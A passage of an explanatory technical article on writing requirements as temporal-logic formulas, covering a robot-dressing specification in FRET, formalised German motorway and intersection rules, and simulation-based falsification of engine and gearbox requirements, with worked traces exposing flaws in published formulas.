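- pause the arm and remind the user to keep still when a collision is possible
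- alert a user who moves outside the robot's operating range
- make an emergency stop when there is a risk of collision

The designer could choose among the measures in the advice, but the formal version requires all of them. It also requires a pause for a possible collision and an emergency stop for a risk of collision, so somebody has to define the boundary between these two conditions.

The advice for hazard S11, from a different stage of the task, was that the robot should pause if the user moves when close to it. The team decided that this was the same as the first part of S17 and wrote one FRETish sentence for both: "When potentialCollisionDetected Robot shall immediately satisfy trajectoryPaused & userReminderIssued". This is reasonable, though a person can move near a robot without a collision becoming likely.

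| Category | English requirements | Distinct FRETish requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and risk mitigation | 48 | 42 |
| Communication and decision support | 42 | 35 |
| Team capabilities and authority | 34 | 20 |
| Information sharing and awareness | 11 | 9 |
| Control and coordination | 10 | 10 |
| Team performance monitoring | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 146 | 117 |

Three FRETish sentences appear in more than one category, so if the table counts them in each, there are slightly fewer than 117 different sentences.

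Two requirements with different meanings share one of these sentences. C05_a requires the robot to listen for the user's voice while it is itself speaking, and C05_b requires it to stop speaking when the user starts. Both became a sentence that links "user speech detected during audio feedback" to "audio feedback stopped". A robot that switches off its microphone whenever it speaks never detects any speech, so it satisfies that sentence vacuously while violating C05_a. The team noticed this loss and warned against treating identical FRETish as proof of identical meaning. A separate variable for whether the user is actually speaking would fix the problem, much as Ladkin advised for the A320.

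Vague words can also remain in variable names. R61 requires the robot to "respond appropriately" when it can't move the garment, and its FRETish version uses the variable "appropriate_user_input_requested". This version has an exact form but still doesn't define what counts as appropriate.

### "Immediately", "before" and no timing at all

Of the 117 requirements, 44 use "immediately" and 38 use "before". Both were less common in four earlier FRET studies, which most often used "eventually", "always" and "at the next timepoint". The difference makes sense because a machine that touches people must react to what they do and finish one step before starting the next.

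Requirement S04_a concerns a robot that loses track of where the user is: "Upon loss_of_user_tracking Robot shall immediately satisfy motion_stopped". "Upon" introduces a trigger condition, so this trace satisfies the requirement:

| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User tracking lost | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Robot stopped | no | yes | no | no |

This requirement lets the robot halt for one moment and then move on without knowing where the user is. With "whenever", which the team used in other requirements, the robot would have to stay still until it found the user again. Another requirement may forbid it to restart.

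Delgado Bellamy and colleagues warn that emergency stops, which safety standards often recommend, can harm a person whom the robot is dressing or helping to balance. A formula can specify when the robot must stop, but someone who has studied dressing should decide whether it freezes, lets go or backs away when the person's arm is halfway into a sleeve.

R77 is meant to ensure that the robot finishes only when the person is properly dressed: "Robot shall before dressing_complete satisfy correct_dressing_performed". Its formula forbids completion only until correct dressing has happened once. If the trace covers a whole day, a robot that dresses somebody correctly in the morning can dress them incorrectly in the evening and still declare the dressing complete. The requirement works if every dressing starts a new trace, but this assumption is unstated.

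Four of the 117 requirements have no timing word, so FRETish applies its default, "eventually". All four concern communication and decision support, where a late message may be useless. The same default affects a nursing-home example from Mirani, Raimondi and Troquard (2026), written in *SLEECinFRET*, a version of FRET for social and ethical rules. Their rule that a robot must not open the window in freezing weather is written as "whenever temperature_below_freezing Component shall satisfy !open_window", where the exclamation mark means "not". Because the rule lacks "immediately", it allows the robot to open the window in freezing weather as long as it shuts it later.

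### Conflicts and missing starting points

The Manchester team ran FRET's realisability check on each category separately. In the safety category, the checker crashed on one group of requirements, timed out on two, and found four that no robot could satisfy even at the first moment. Three other categories also failed at the first moment, and some of their checks timed out. The team concluded that the requirements specify too little about the robot's starting state.

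R77 illustrates how this can happen, although the paper doesn't list the requirements involved. Its formula is false if dressing is already complete at the first moment. If an engineer declares "dressing_complete" as an input, the checker may set it to true at the start, which violates R77 before the robot does anything. The specification needs the assumption that dressing is initially incomplete, which is easy to omit because it seems obvious.

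In the communication category the checker found a real conflict between these requirements:

| Requirement | When it applies | What the robot must do |
|---|---|---|
| C02_a | Whenever there is ambiguity or risk | Confirm the command immediately |
| S02 | Whenever the spoken command is incomplete | Use several means of communication before confirming |
| S03_b | Whenever background noise is too loud | Use several means of communication before confirming |

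If a command is both ambiguous and incomplete, the robot must confirm it immediately and must also do something else first. S02 and S03_b apply with a probability above 0.9. The checker ignores this threshold, but including it wouldn't remove the conflict, because if the robot confirms immediately, the probability that it did something else first is zero.

The team proposed changing C02_a so that, whenever there is ambiguity or risk, the robot uses several means of communication before confirming. They ran the check again but did not report the outcome. The three sentences no longer conflict, because a robot that never confirms anything satisfies them all. But the change also weakens C02_a, which originally required the robot to confirm a doubtful command and now only restricts how it confirms if it does so. Two related requirements, on validating commands and on refusing unsafe ones, may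 make up for this. Keeping the original duty would take a second sentence with a deadline, such as confirming within ten seconds.

Checking each category separately also misses conflicts between categories. Suppose the user speaks just as a collision becomes possible. C05_b requires the robot to stop talking, and S17 requires it to remind the user to keep still. If the reminder is spoken, the robot can't do both. Even checking all the requirements together would miss this conflict unless the specification stated that the reminder is a kind of audio feedback, because the logic otherwise treats the two names as unrelated.

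### Choosing a formula from a catalogue

Engineers write their own sentences in FRETish, but an older approach gives them formulas to choose from. In 1999, Matthew Dwyer, George Avrunin and James Corbett published a set of specification patterns, which are requirements that recur across many systems, each with a template formula. For example, to use the "response" pattern, G(p → F q), an engineer replaces p with an event and q with the reaction to it.

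Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019), in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, did the same for mobile robots. They collected 245 requirements from robotics papers and derived 22 patterns for moving between places, avoiding them and reacting to events. Their opening example is a robot that must visit the kitchen and then the office. A specialist might write F(kitchen ∧ F office), but a robot that goes to the office, then the kitchen, then the office again also satisfies this. Forbidding the early office visit requires a further clause, (¬office) U kitchen. The catalogue has separate patterns for the two versions, so the engineer has to notice the difference to choose between them.

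To see how well the patterns fit real requirements, two members of the team independently read 436 requirements from tools for programming robots.

| Outcome | Requirements |
|---|---|
| The patterns could not express it | 66 |
| At least one reader found it ambiguous | 102 |
| Both found it clear and chose the same patterns | 112 |
| Both found it clear and chose different patterns | 156 |

Menghi and colleagues stress that the patterns could express 370 of the 436. The bottom row is more revealing, because it shows that when both readers thought a sentence was clear, they still disagreed about its pattern 58% of the time, even though they had written the catalogue. Some of the different patterns they chose may describe the same behaviour, and neither reader could ask the engineers what they had meant. Even so, finding a sentence clear seems to be poor evidence that others will understand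 it the same way.

The team also reported that the patterns covered 1,154 of 1,251 existing formulas. Most of the 1,251 came from one tool, and the original patterns matched only 424 of that tool's 1,216. Another 442 matched variants that the team added after seeing those formulas, so the total is weaker evidence of how well the catalogue would cover new missions.

A template can also carry an error into every requirement that uses it. The catalogue's "past avoidance" pattern is meant to express the rule that if the robot enters place 1, it must not have visited place 2 before. Its template is (¬place2) U place1. Because "until" (U) requires its second part to happen, a robot that visits neither place violates the formula even though it follows the rule. Using "weak until" instead would fix this.

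Menghi and colleagues tested the templates on simulated buildings. They also worked with BOSCH and PAL Robotics to define five missions, such as delivering coffee and checking a shop for intruders at night, which real robots carried out correctly. The researchers did not test whether roboticists choose the right patterns, and listed user studies as future work. Both catalogues are still in use. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) builds its library for robot instructions from them and sends whatever the patterns don't cover to a separate translator.

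### Ten months on an engine controller

The Manchester team had an expert on the dressing robot to consult. *FRETting about Requirements* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier project in which researchers at Maynooth University in Ireland formalised requirements for the software controller of an airliner's jet engine. They worked with the United Technologies Research Center, whose engineers had written the requirements. The two groups met for an hour every month for ten months, with extra meetings when necessary. These meetings took at least as many hours as the dressing team's discussions but covered a tenth as many sentences.

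The company supplied 14 requirements and 20 test cases. A typical requirement begins "Under sensor faults, while tracking pilot commands" and asks the controller to meet its control objectives. After "e.g." it names three: how long the engine takes to settle, how far it overshoots, and how much error remains, each within acceptable limits. The researchers first copied its structure, turning each phrase into a true-or-false variable:

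if ((sensorfaults) & (trackingPilotCommands)) Controller shall satisfy (controlObjectives)

The variables in this draft left many details undefined, and the meetings supplied them. The company said that the three control objectives listed after "e.g." were the only ones. It explained that "tracking pilot commands" meant a specific change in thrust after the pilot moves the controls. It also explained when the duty begins and ends, which the English had left out. The researchers wrote these details into 28 further requirements, called children, beneath the original 14. They admitted that they had misunderstood some of the text at first.

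The 14 parent requirements have no timing word, so each means "eventually". One limits shaft speed, but an engine that runs far too fast for a minute and then slows down still satisfies it. The child requirements have timings, but the weak parent requirements remain in the set.

Some of the child requirements have problems of their own. One applies when a sensor's reading is missing or differs from its normal value by more than R per cent, but the corresponding test case describes a reading that differs by "at most" R per cent. If R is 5, the test case covers a reading that is 2% off, but the requirement does not apply to it. The English phrase "under sensor faults" fits both conditions. The company's reviewers checked the child requirements for errors and omissions, but the mismatch remains in the published version.

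Another problem is that the condition requires the engine's thrust to be V1, its old value, while the response requires it to be V2, the new one. In FRETish, a response with "until" must hold from the moment the condition becomes true, so the engine would need both thrusts at once. Farrell and colleagues noticed that the same variable appeared in both the condition and the response. They meant the response to update it, and suggested that FRETish should mark such changes.

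The company's engineers found the FRETish "much more clear" than the English. They said the tool was useful "because it forces you to think about the actual meaning" of the requirements. They already knew other formal tools, so engineers who don't may not agree.

Many of the 28 child requirements repeat the same long conditions, and each time the meetings changed a definition, the researchers had to edit every copy by hand. They therefore built *MU-FRET*, a tool hosted by the European project VALU3S. It lets a user move a repeated part, such as the definition of a sensor fault, into a separate requirement and refer to it from the others. The tool then uses a model checker to prove that the rewritten requirement behaves the same as the old one. This proof guards against errors introduced by the rewriting but not against mistakes already in the original, though an engineer who later finds such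 a mistake in the repeated part has to correct it in only one place.

The dressing team had the same problem. Five of their requirements include a two-stage procedure for recovering from failures, and they had to edit all five whenever the domain expert clarified it. They plan to try Mu-FRET, but it won't help with another difficulty. In discussions, the expert used "valid", "accurate", "correct" and "safe" for slightly different properties of the robot's data. Data had to be valid and accurate before it could be correct, and FRET can't record that one variable depends on others in this way.

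## German motorway law written as formulas for automated cars

The team that formalised requirements for the dressing robot could ask an expert what "timely" meant, but a legislature wrote traffic law for human drivers, and judges settle what it means, usually after a crash. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), by Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich, expresses nine rules for motorway driving as formulas. It draws on the German road traffic regulations (Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung, or StVO), the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and a legal commentary. An automated car can check a planned path against such formulas before driving it, and an investigator can check a recording afterwards.

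### From statute to formula

The Munich method has four steps:

1. Extract the rules from statutes, court decisions and lawyers' advice.
2. Restate each rule in precise everyday language, including the situation in which it applies.
3. Define the predicates that the rule needs. These are atomic propositions about one or more vehicles, such as "car A is in front of car B".
4. Combine the predicates into a formula in metric temporal logic (MTL) that matches the restated sentence.

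Step 2 often splits a provision. Section 4(1) of the StVO, for example, covers both the distance to the vehicle ahead and sudden braking, so it became two rules.

Lawyers review the restated sentences because few of them could review a formula. Two members of the Robotics Law Research Center at the University of Würzburg gave legal support for a 2022 extension to intersections. Neither paper reports what the lawyers objected to or changed. The lawyers approve only the sentences, so the engineers are responsible for the predicates and formulas.

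### The safe-distance rule

Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, quote an English translation of section 4(1). A driver behind another vehicle must, "as a rule", keep enough distance to stop safely even if that vehicle suddenly brakes. The Munich restatement drops "as a rule" and adds an allowance. If another vehicle cuts in and leaves too small a gap, the automated car must restore the safe distance within a fixed time after the cut-in began. With shortened names and the team's value of three seconds, the formula is

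G((same_lane ∧ in_front ∧ ¬O[0,3](cut_in ∧ ¬Y cut_in)) → safe_distance)

The innermost part uses Y ("at the previous moment") to pick out the moment when a cut-in starts. O[0,3] is true if that moment was at most three seconds ago. The car must therefore keep a safe distance from any vehicle ahead in its lane, unless that vehicle began cutting in during the last three seconds.

In the trace below, another car moves in 8 metres ahead at the same speed, and the automated car does nothing about it.

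| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other car shares the lane | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Other car is cutting in | no | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Cut-in began in the last 3 seconds | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Formula requires a safe distance | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The formula fails at second 5 if 8 metres is too close. Without the Y, a car that straddled the lane marking for ten seconds would renew the allowance at every reading. Even with the Y, the allowance can restart, because the cut-in predicate requires the other car to point towards the lane. A car that straightens up on the marking and then turns in again therefore begins a second cut-in.

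The formula says nothing about how many metres are safe. That is in the predicate, which compares the gap with

v_ego² / (2 × b_ego) − v_other² / (2 × b_other) + v_ego × t

The safe distance is the distance the automated car (the "ego" vehicle) needs to brake to a stop, minus the distance the vehicle ahead needs, plus the distance the automated car travels during its reaction time t. Maierhofer and colleagues set the hardest braking at 10 metres per second squared for the automated car and 10.5 for the vehicle ahead, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. Where a motorway has no speed limit, they assume a speed of 36.66 metres per second, or 132 kilometres per hour. For two cars at that speed, the safe distance is 67.2 − 64.0 + 11.0 = 14.2 metres.

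| Assumptions at 132 km/h | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| The Munich values | 14.2 m |
| Reaction time of 1 second | 39.9 m |
| Automated car brakes at only 8 m/s² | 31.0 m |
| Vehicle ahead is a lorry at 80 km/h | 54.7 m |

None of these values comes from the statute. The paper lists the braking rates, the reaction time and the three seconds as "user-defined parameters". With these values, an automated car may follow at 14 metres. Under a German rule of thumb, drivers keep a distance in metres equal to half their speed in km/h, which would be 66 metres here. A lawyer could approve the restated sentence without learning that the car may follow so much more closely.

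By this calculation, the automated car could also easily correct the unsafe gap after the cut-in. Near this speed, the safe distance shrinks by about 4 metres for each metre per second that the automated car slows down. In the trace, slowing by about 6 kilometres per hour would make the 8-metre gap safe under the formula, until the automated car matched the other car's speed again.

The Munich safe-distance rule is still in use. *SanDRA* (2025) uses it as an example in describing a planner in which a language model chooses manoeuvres and a separate program checks them. The model's prompt contains no traffic rules because the model might interpret them ambiguously.

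### Distance rules that engineers wrote themselves

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) reaches a similar formula without starting from law. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, published it in 2017. It defines the distances a car should keep and its "proper response" when a situation becomes dangerous. If every vehicle responds properly, none should cause a crash. Unlike the Munich formula, RSS assumes that the following car accelerates as hard as it can throughout its reaction time. With the Munich values, including a maximum acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, RSS requires 20 metres at 132 kilometres per hour, compared with 14.2 under the Munich formula. If the following car then brakes at only 4 metres per second squared, RSS requires about 129 metres.

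Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2022), object that RSS has no legal basis because its rules don't come from any national law. This is a fair objection to the rules about who must respond and how, but a weaker one to the distance, because the Munich group's distance doesn't come from law either.

*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (Reimann, Bray and colleagues, 2024) uses the safe distance from RSS, without its rules on responsibility, to define "danger" in 24 test scenarios from an international standard, such as a car cutting in too closely. This left fewer thresholds to choose. The early formulas lacked a clause requiring the scenario to begin safely, so most were true of any recording that started with two cars already too close.

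In its original 2021 version, United Nations Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping required a gap of 1.6 seconds at 60 kilometres per hour, or about 27 metres, while the Munich formula gives 5.7 metres. If another vehicle cut in, the car had to restore the gap at the next available opportunity without harsh braking, but the regulation set no limit in seconds.

### Braking without a reason

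The other half of section 4(1) forbids a driver to brake hard without good reason. The Munich formula for it is very short, G(¬unnecessary_braking), so all the meaning is in the predicate. As printed, its definition has the form

unnecessary_braking ↔ (braking → (harsh_with_no_car_ahead ∨ harsh_despite_safe_gap))

When a car isn't braking, the "if" part is false, which makes the implication true, so the car counts as braking unnecessarily. Cruising at a steady speed therefore breaks the rule. The team reported that 95% of real drivers complied, so its program must have used a different definition, presumably with ∧ in place of the arrow. Anyone who implements the printed version will get wrong results. The lawyers' review could not have caught the error, because the restated sentence is correct.

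The intended definition also had a fault. It compared the car's braking with that of the vehicles ahead and allowed a difference of up to 2 metres per second squared. If the car ahead accelerates at 1.5 and the automated car eases off, slowing at 0.6, the difference is 2.1 and the slowing counts as unnecessary braking. In *Predictive Monitoring of Traffic Rules* (2021), Gressenbuch and Althoff rewrote the rule so that braking at less than 2 metres per second squared is always allowed. Harder braking is allowed only if the vehicle directly ahead is too close or is braking hard itself.

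In both versions, only other vehicles can justify hard braking. A car that brakes hard for a tyre on an otherwise empty carriageway violates both formulas, although the Vienna Convention allows abrupt braking for safety.

### What the formulas found in real traffic

The Munich team ran its monitor on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, nearly all from a set of drone films of German motorways. Each recording lasts several seconds.

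| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.92% |
| Keep to the speed limits | 77.92% |
| Do not brake unnecessarily | 94.93% |
| Do not drive faster than traffic to the left | 99.17% |
| Do not impede the traffic flow | 99.79% |
| Do not stop | 100% |
| Do not turn round or reverse | 100% |
| Leave an emergency lane in congestion | 100% |
| All of these rules | 36.56% |

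The team tested its ninth rule, about making room for vehicles that join the motorway, on a hand-made scenario instead of the films, which showed no access ramps.

Most of the evidence on distance suggests that the drivers were at fault. The formula was lenient, since it required only 14 metres at 132 kilometres per hour and assumed a machine's reaction time of 0.3 seconds. Esterle and colleagues assumed a reaction time of one second and found many more violations than an earlier study that had left reaction time out. They also found that about one lane change in four left too little room for the vehicle behind.

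Some of the 37% may be drivers who closed in on a lorry just before pulling out to pass it. They break the formula, which requires a gap of 55 metres at 132 kilometres per hour, but a court might treat them more leniently because of the words "as a rule". A driver who was too close for one reading also counts the same in the 37% as one who tailgated throughout. Gressenbuch and Althoff counted readings instead of vehicles in the full set of films, and found the distance too short in 11.47% of readings.

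The speed rule leaves little to interpret, so the 22% of vehicles that broke it were probably speeding, though the formula counts even one kilometre per hour over the limit as a violation. The shares of vehicles that broke each rule add up to 65.3%, and 63.4% broke at least one, so few vehicles broke two, and speeders and tailgaters were mostly different drivers.

The scores of 100% are less informative, although Maierhofer and colleagues take them as a sign that the formulas raise no false alarms. The emergency-lane rule applies only in congestion, and the films contain none, so every vehicle satisfied it automatically, and a formula that could never fail would also have scored 100%.

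Traffic recordings, like the model checker in the flight guidance project, are better at exposing formulas that demand too much than formulas that demand too little. Esterle and colleagues suggest that a violation rate close to 100% would probably mean the formalisation contains a mistake. They also refined their predicates after seeing what drivers did. Checking formulas against recordings is a sensible way to find mistakes, but an engineer who loosens a threshold until most drivers comply has described how people drive, which may not be what the law requires.

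### Stop signs and yellow lights

The 2022 paper applied the same four steps to intersections. Its stop-sign rule requires a car to stand still for three seconds within one metre of the stop line before crossing it. The statute requires drivers to stop and give way, but the legal text that the paper quotes mentions no duration, so a driver who stops completely for two seconds breaks the formula but not the law. About 90% of the recorded vehicles complied, but most of them never crossed a line with a stop sign, so compliance among those that did must have been much lower. The paper attributes the violations to drivers who rolled slowly over the line, which is illegal, and drivers who stopped on or just past it.

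The rule for yellow lights contains a more serious translation error. The restated sentence forbids a car to cross on yellow if it can stop before the intersection without braking harder than 4 metres per second squared. In simplified form, the formula is

G((yellow ∧ (can_stop S ¬yellow)) → ¬cross)

S means "since", so the rule applies only if the car has been able to stop at every moment since the light turned yellow. For example, a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour needs about 24 metres to stop when braking at that rate. The light turns yellow when the car is 40 metres from the line, and the driver keeps going.

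| Seconds after yellow | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metres to the line | 40 | 26 | 12 |
| Car can still stop | yes | yes | no |
| Formula forbids crossing | yes | yes | no |

The driver had plenty of room and ignored the light. By the time the car reaches the line it can no longer stop, so the formula permits it to cross. The same happens to every car that drives through at normal speed while the light is yellow. A version that remembers the situation when the light changed would be

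G((yellow S (yellow ∧ ¬Y yellow ∧ can_stop)) → ¬cross)

The restated sentence has a milder form of the same weakness, because "can stop" doesn't specify when. A lawyer would naturally take it to mean when the light changed. The tests were unlikely to reveal the problem, because the real intersections had signs instead of lights, and the hand-made example shown for this rule in the paper has a car running a red light.

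Wan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules*, propose a check that might have found this error. They translate a Chinese traffic rule twice, once as an MTL formula and once as a state machine, which lists the possible situations and the steps between them. A program then tests whether the two always agree, and a model checker tests the formula against properties taken from the state machine. A state machine for the yellow light would probably have a "must stop" state that the car enters when the light changes, which would conflict with the formula in the example above. However, the check will miss a mistake if the same people write both versions from the same misreading of the law.

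### Law that is open on purpose

Legal philosophers object to the formulas on stronger grounds than these mistakes. They say that legal rules have "open texture", a term H. L. A. Hart made familiar, meaning that a rule has clear cases and a margin where somebody has to judge. On this view the vagueness is useful because legislators cannot foresee every situation, and a formula that removes the margin changes the law.

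The StVO forbids driving so slowly "without good reason" that it impedes traffic. The Munich formula allows a few reasons, such as a slow vehicle ahead, a lower speed limit or poor visibility. On an empty motorway without a limit, a car violates the formula at any speed up to 78 kilometres per hour. A driver with a damaged tyre who continues to the next exit at 60 also violates it, although most judges would accept the reason.

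Maierhofer and colleagues reply that traffic law is vague because courts have to decide cases with little evidence, whereas an automated car records everything around it. This answers only part of the objection, because a recording can show that the car drove at 60, but somebody still has to judge whether the tyre was a good reason for that speed.

Another reply is that courts have already narrowed many vague terms. The StVO requires a "substantially higher speed" for overtaking, and a court ruled that for lorries this means 10 kilometres per hour faster. Esterle and colleagues used the same figure for cars because they found no other. Where courts have given no number, engineers choose their own. The StVO lets drivers leave the right-hand lane in dense traffic, and Esterle and colleagues defined "dense" as eight or more vehicles within 20 metres. They did their analysis without lawyers and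 ask for legal experts to check it.

The most practical reply is that an automated car must choose some following distance even if the law doesn't give an exact one. A regulator can read and dispute a number written in a formula. That justifies writing the number down, but a car that satisfies the formula may still have broken the law.

### Exceptions and ranked rules

Esterle and colleagues handle exceptions by adding them to the condition of a rule. The ban on passing on the right, for example, applies only when the car is in neither dense traffic nor an acceleration lane. This works when the statute lists its exceptions, but the StVO doesn't always do so. On a motorway, traffic on the main carriageway has right of way, but when a lane ends, drivers in the next lane must let others merge in turn. The StVO doesn't make either rule an exception to the other. German courts have held that merging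 drivers may not force their way in, and after a crash they often divide the blame.

Manas and Paschke, in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, attach an exception to the response instead. At a red light, the car must stop before the line, *or* an emergency vehicle must be behind it and the car must cross the line:

G(red → (stopped_at_line ∨ (emergency_vehicle_behind ∧ cross_line)))

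Manas and Paschke present a car that stays put and blocks the emergency vehicle as a violation, but a stationary car satisfies the part before "or", so the formula is true. They intended to require cars to make way, but their formula only permits it. They also define "behind" as a distance of at most one metre, so the formula does not allow a car to move for an ambulance three metres away.

Other researchers use logics in which a conclusion holds unless someone establishes an exception, which is closer to how lawyers argue. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) uses Logical English, a restricted form of English that translates into the programming language Prolog. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) also translates traffic rules into Prolog.

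When two rules conflict, the car needs a ranking to decide which to break. In 2019 Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed "rulebooks" that provide one. Each possible path gets a score for how badly it breaks each rule, and the car compares paths on the most important rule before considering less important ones. If a fallen tree blocks the lane, "do not hit anything" ranks above "do not cross a solid line", so the car crosses the line by as little as it can. If the rules were plain formulas joined by "and", every path that crosses the line even slightly would be illegal. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) applies this ranked comparison to formulas, and *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, describes similar methods that relax lower-ranked rules when necessary. The statute seldom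 gives the order, so whoever writes the rulebook makes a legal judgement each time two rules conflict.

The law does set the priority of police directions, which Section 36 of the StVO places above all other traffic rules. Neither the Munich intersection rules nor the motorway rules cover police signals. The ban on stopping exempts a car only if it is in congestion or behind a stationary vehicle, so a car that is first in line breaks the formula if it obeys an officer on foot who stops the traffic. Engineers would have to add the same exception to every formula or put one rule about the police near the top of a ranked rulebook.

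Driverless cars in the United States have had trouble with such directions. In November 2026 the California Highway Patrol held back traffic on a freeway while officers cleared debris. A Waymo robotaxi edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars until officers closed the gap, according to Potter in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, mainly because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones, according to its spokesman, quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo also recalled all 4,488 of its cars, partly because they had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. These accounts don't show whether the software lacked a rule, ranked its rules wrongly or failed to recognise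 the officers.

Another country's rules would need their own formulas. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) stresses that a driver's duties depend on the situation and the jurisdiction, and proposes a system that looks up the provisions that apply to each scene. The Munich team designed its predicates for reuse, so "in the same lane" can be used in any country's formulas, but lawyers in each country would have to review the restated rules and, ideally, the numbers in them.

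## Engine and gearbox requirements tested by simulation

Engineers who develop an engine or gearbox usually have a simulation of the car and can test it with any pedal inputs, whereas the Munich team checked its traffic rules against recordings of drivers. Many engine and gearbox requirements concern quantities that change continuously, such as speed or the mixture of fuel and air, so signal temporal logic (STL) suits them. Most of the simulation models are too complicated for a model checker, so engineers run them many times and look for a run that violates the formula.

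### A fuel controller and a gearbox

Researchers still test this method on two simulated cars from 2014. Jin, Deshmukh and colleagues, in *Powertrain Control Verification Benchmark*, describe a fuel controller modelled at Toyota. A catalytic converter works best when the engine takes in 14.7 grams of air per gram of fuel, and the controller has to hold that ratio while the driver moves the throttle, the valve that admits air. After each sudden rise or fall of the throttle, the ratio must settle to within 2% of its target in one second and stay there until the next such change. With "error" for the relative distance from 14.7 and T for the end of the run, the STL version is

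G[11,T]((rise ∨ fall) → G[1,5] |error| < 0.02)

The formula starts at second 11 because the controller spends ten seconds in a start-up mode and gets one more to settle. The window ends 5 seconds after a throttle change. In the tests the throttle changes every 5 to 15 seconds, but the testing tool, S-TaLiRo, could not adjust the window to each run, so the team used the shortest gap. If the gap is 15 seconds, the formula ignores the last ten.

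Hoxha, Abbas and Fainekos (2015), in *Benchmarks for Temporal Logic Requirements for Automotive Systems*, adapted a model of an automatic transmission from a Simulink demonstration. Its inputs are the throttle and brake, and its outputs are the car's speed, the engine's speed and the gear. One requirement is that after shifting into first gear, the gearbox must stay there for 2.5 seconds:

G((¬gear1 ∧ X gear1) → G(0,2.5] gear1)

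The round bracket before the 0 excludes the present moment, when the car is still in another gear.

### Robustness: how narrowly a run passes

An STL formula is either true or false of a run, but a program can also calculate its robustness, which measures how far the run is from the borderline between satisfying and breaking the formula. A large positive value means that the run satisfies the formula easily, a small positive value means that it nearly fails, and a negative value means that it breaks the formula. The program calculates robustness for the smallest parts of the formula first, then combines the results.

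| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| speed > 100 | speed − 100 |
| speed < 100 | 100 − speed |
| ¬p | Minus the robustness of p |
| p ∧ q | The smaller of the two |
| p ∨ q | The larger of the two |
| G[a,b] p | The smallest value for p in the window |
| F[a,b] p | The largest value for p in the window |

"And" takes the smaller number because a run that must meet two conditions is only as safe as the condition it comes closest to failing. "Always" is an "and" over all the times it covers, and "eventually" is an "or" over them. An implication p → q is treated as ¬p ∨ q.

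Suppose a car must, within two seconds, exceed 100 miles per hour and then stay above it for two seconds: F[0,2] G[0,2](speed > 100).

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (mph) | 96 | 103 | 108 | 105 | 98 |
| Speed − 100 | −4 | 3 | 8 | 5 | −2 |
| Smallest value from here to two seconds later | −4 | 3 | −2 | | |

The bottom row gives the robustness of the "always" part at each permitted starting moment. "Eventually" takes the largest of these three values, so the robustness of the whole requirement is 3 mph. If the car were 4 mph slower throughout, the robustness would be −1 and the run would fail. A speed limit of 120 mph over the same five readings has a robustness of 12, since the top speed is 108. Joining the two requirements with "and" gives the smaller value, 3, and joining them with "or" gives the larger, 12.

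### Searching for a run that fails

Falsification searches for an input that makes the robustness negative. The program chooses a throttle and brake pattern, simulates the car, calculates the robustness and uses the result to choose the next pattern. If the robustness drops below zero, the engineers have a counterexample they can replay. They may need several, because different defects can violate the same formula. *Counterexample Classification against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting counterexamples by cause.

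Jin and colleagues ran S-TaLiRo with a limit of 1,000 simulations for each of eight requirements. It found no violation of seven, but the eighth failed in the first simulation. That requirement covers the moment when the driver eases off after hard acceleration and the target air-to-fuel ratio jumps from 12.5 to 14.7. The error at that instant is 15%, and the controller could not bring it below 2% within a second.

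The seven other results don't prove that the controller meets those requirements. A throttle can move in infinitely many ways, and 1,000 runs cover few of them. The search can also get stuck near an input where every small change raises the robustness, even though the controller would violate the requirement on a quite different input.

The yearly competition for these tools shows how much the outcome depends on the search method. In Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, eight tools each had ten trials per requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per trial. The table gives the number of trials that found a violation when the inputs changed in steps. Random testing does not use robustness. ARIsTEO searches a faster approximation of the model, ForeSee works through the parts of the formula one at a time, and GLLMPro uses OpenAI's language model GPT-5 to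 propose inputs.

| Requirement | Random | ARIsTEO | ForeSee | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below 120 mph for 20 seconds | 0 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| If the engine stays below 3,000 rpm, speed stays below 50 mph for 8 seconds | 10 | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| Fuel ratio settles after a throttle change, with a tolerance of 0.8% | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

ARIsTEO found no violation of the speed requirement in 15,000 simulations, while GLLMPro's first input, full throttle with no braking, violated it in every trial. That input is an obvious guess for anyone who knows what a throttle is, and GLLMPro's prompt kept the signals' original names. GPT-5 may also have seen the benchmark in training. Random testing did better than its reputation suggests, finding violations of nine of the ten transmission requirements in every trial. Khandait and colleagues did not name a best tool. No tool found a violation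 of a requirement on the pressure in a steam condenser, so either the controller meets that requirement or every tool missed a failure.

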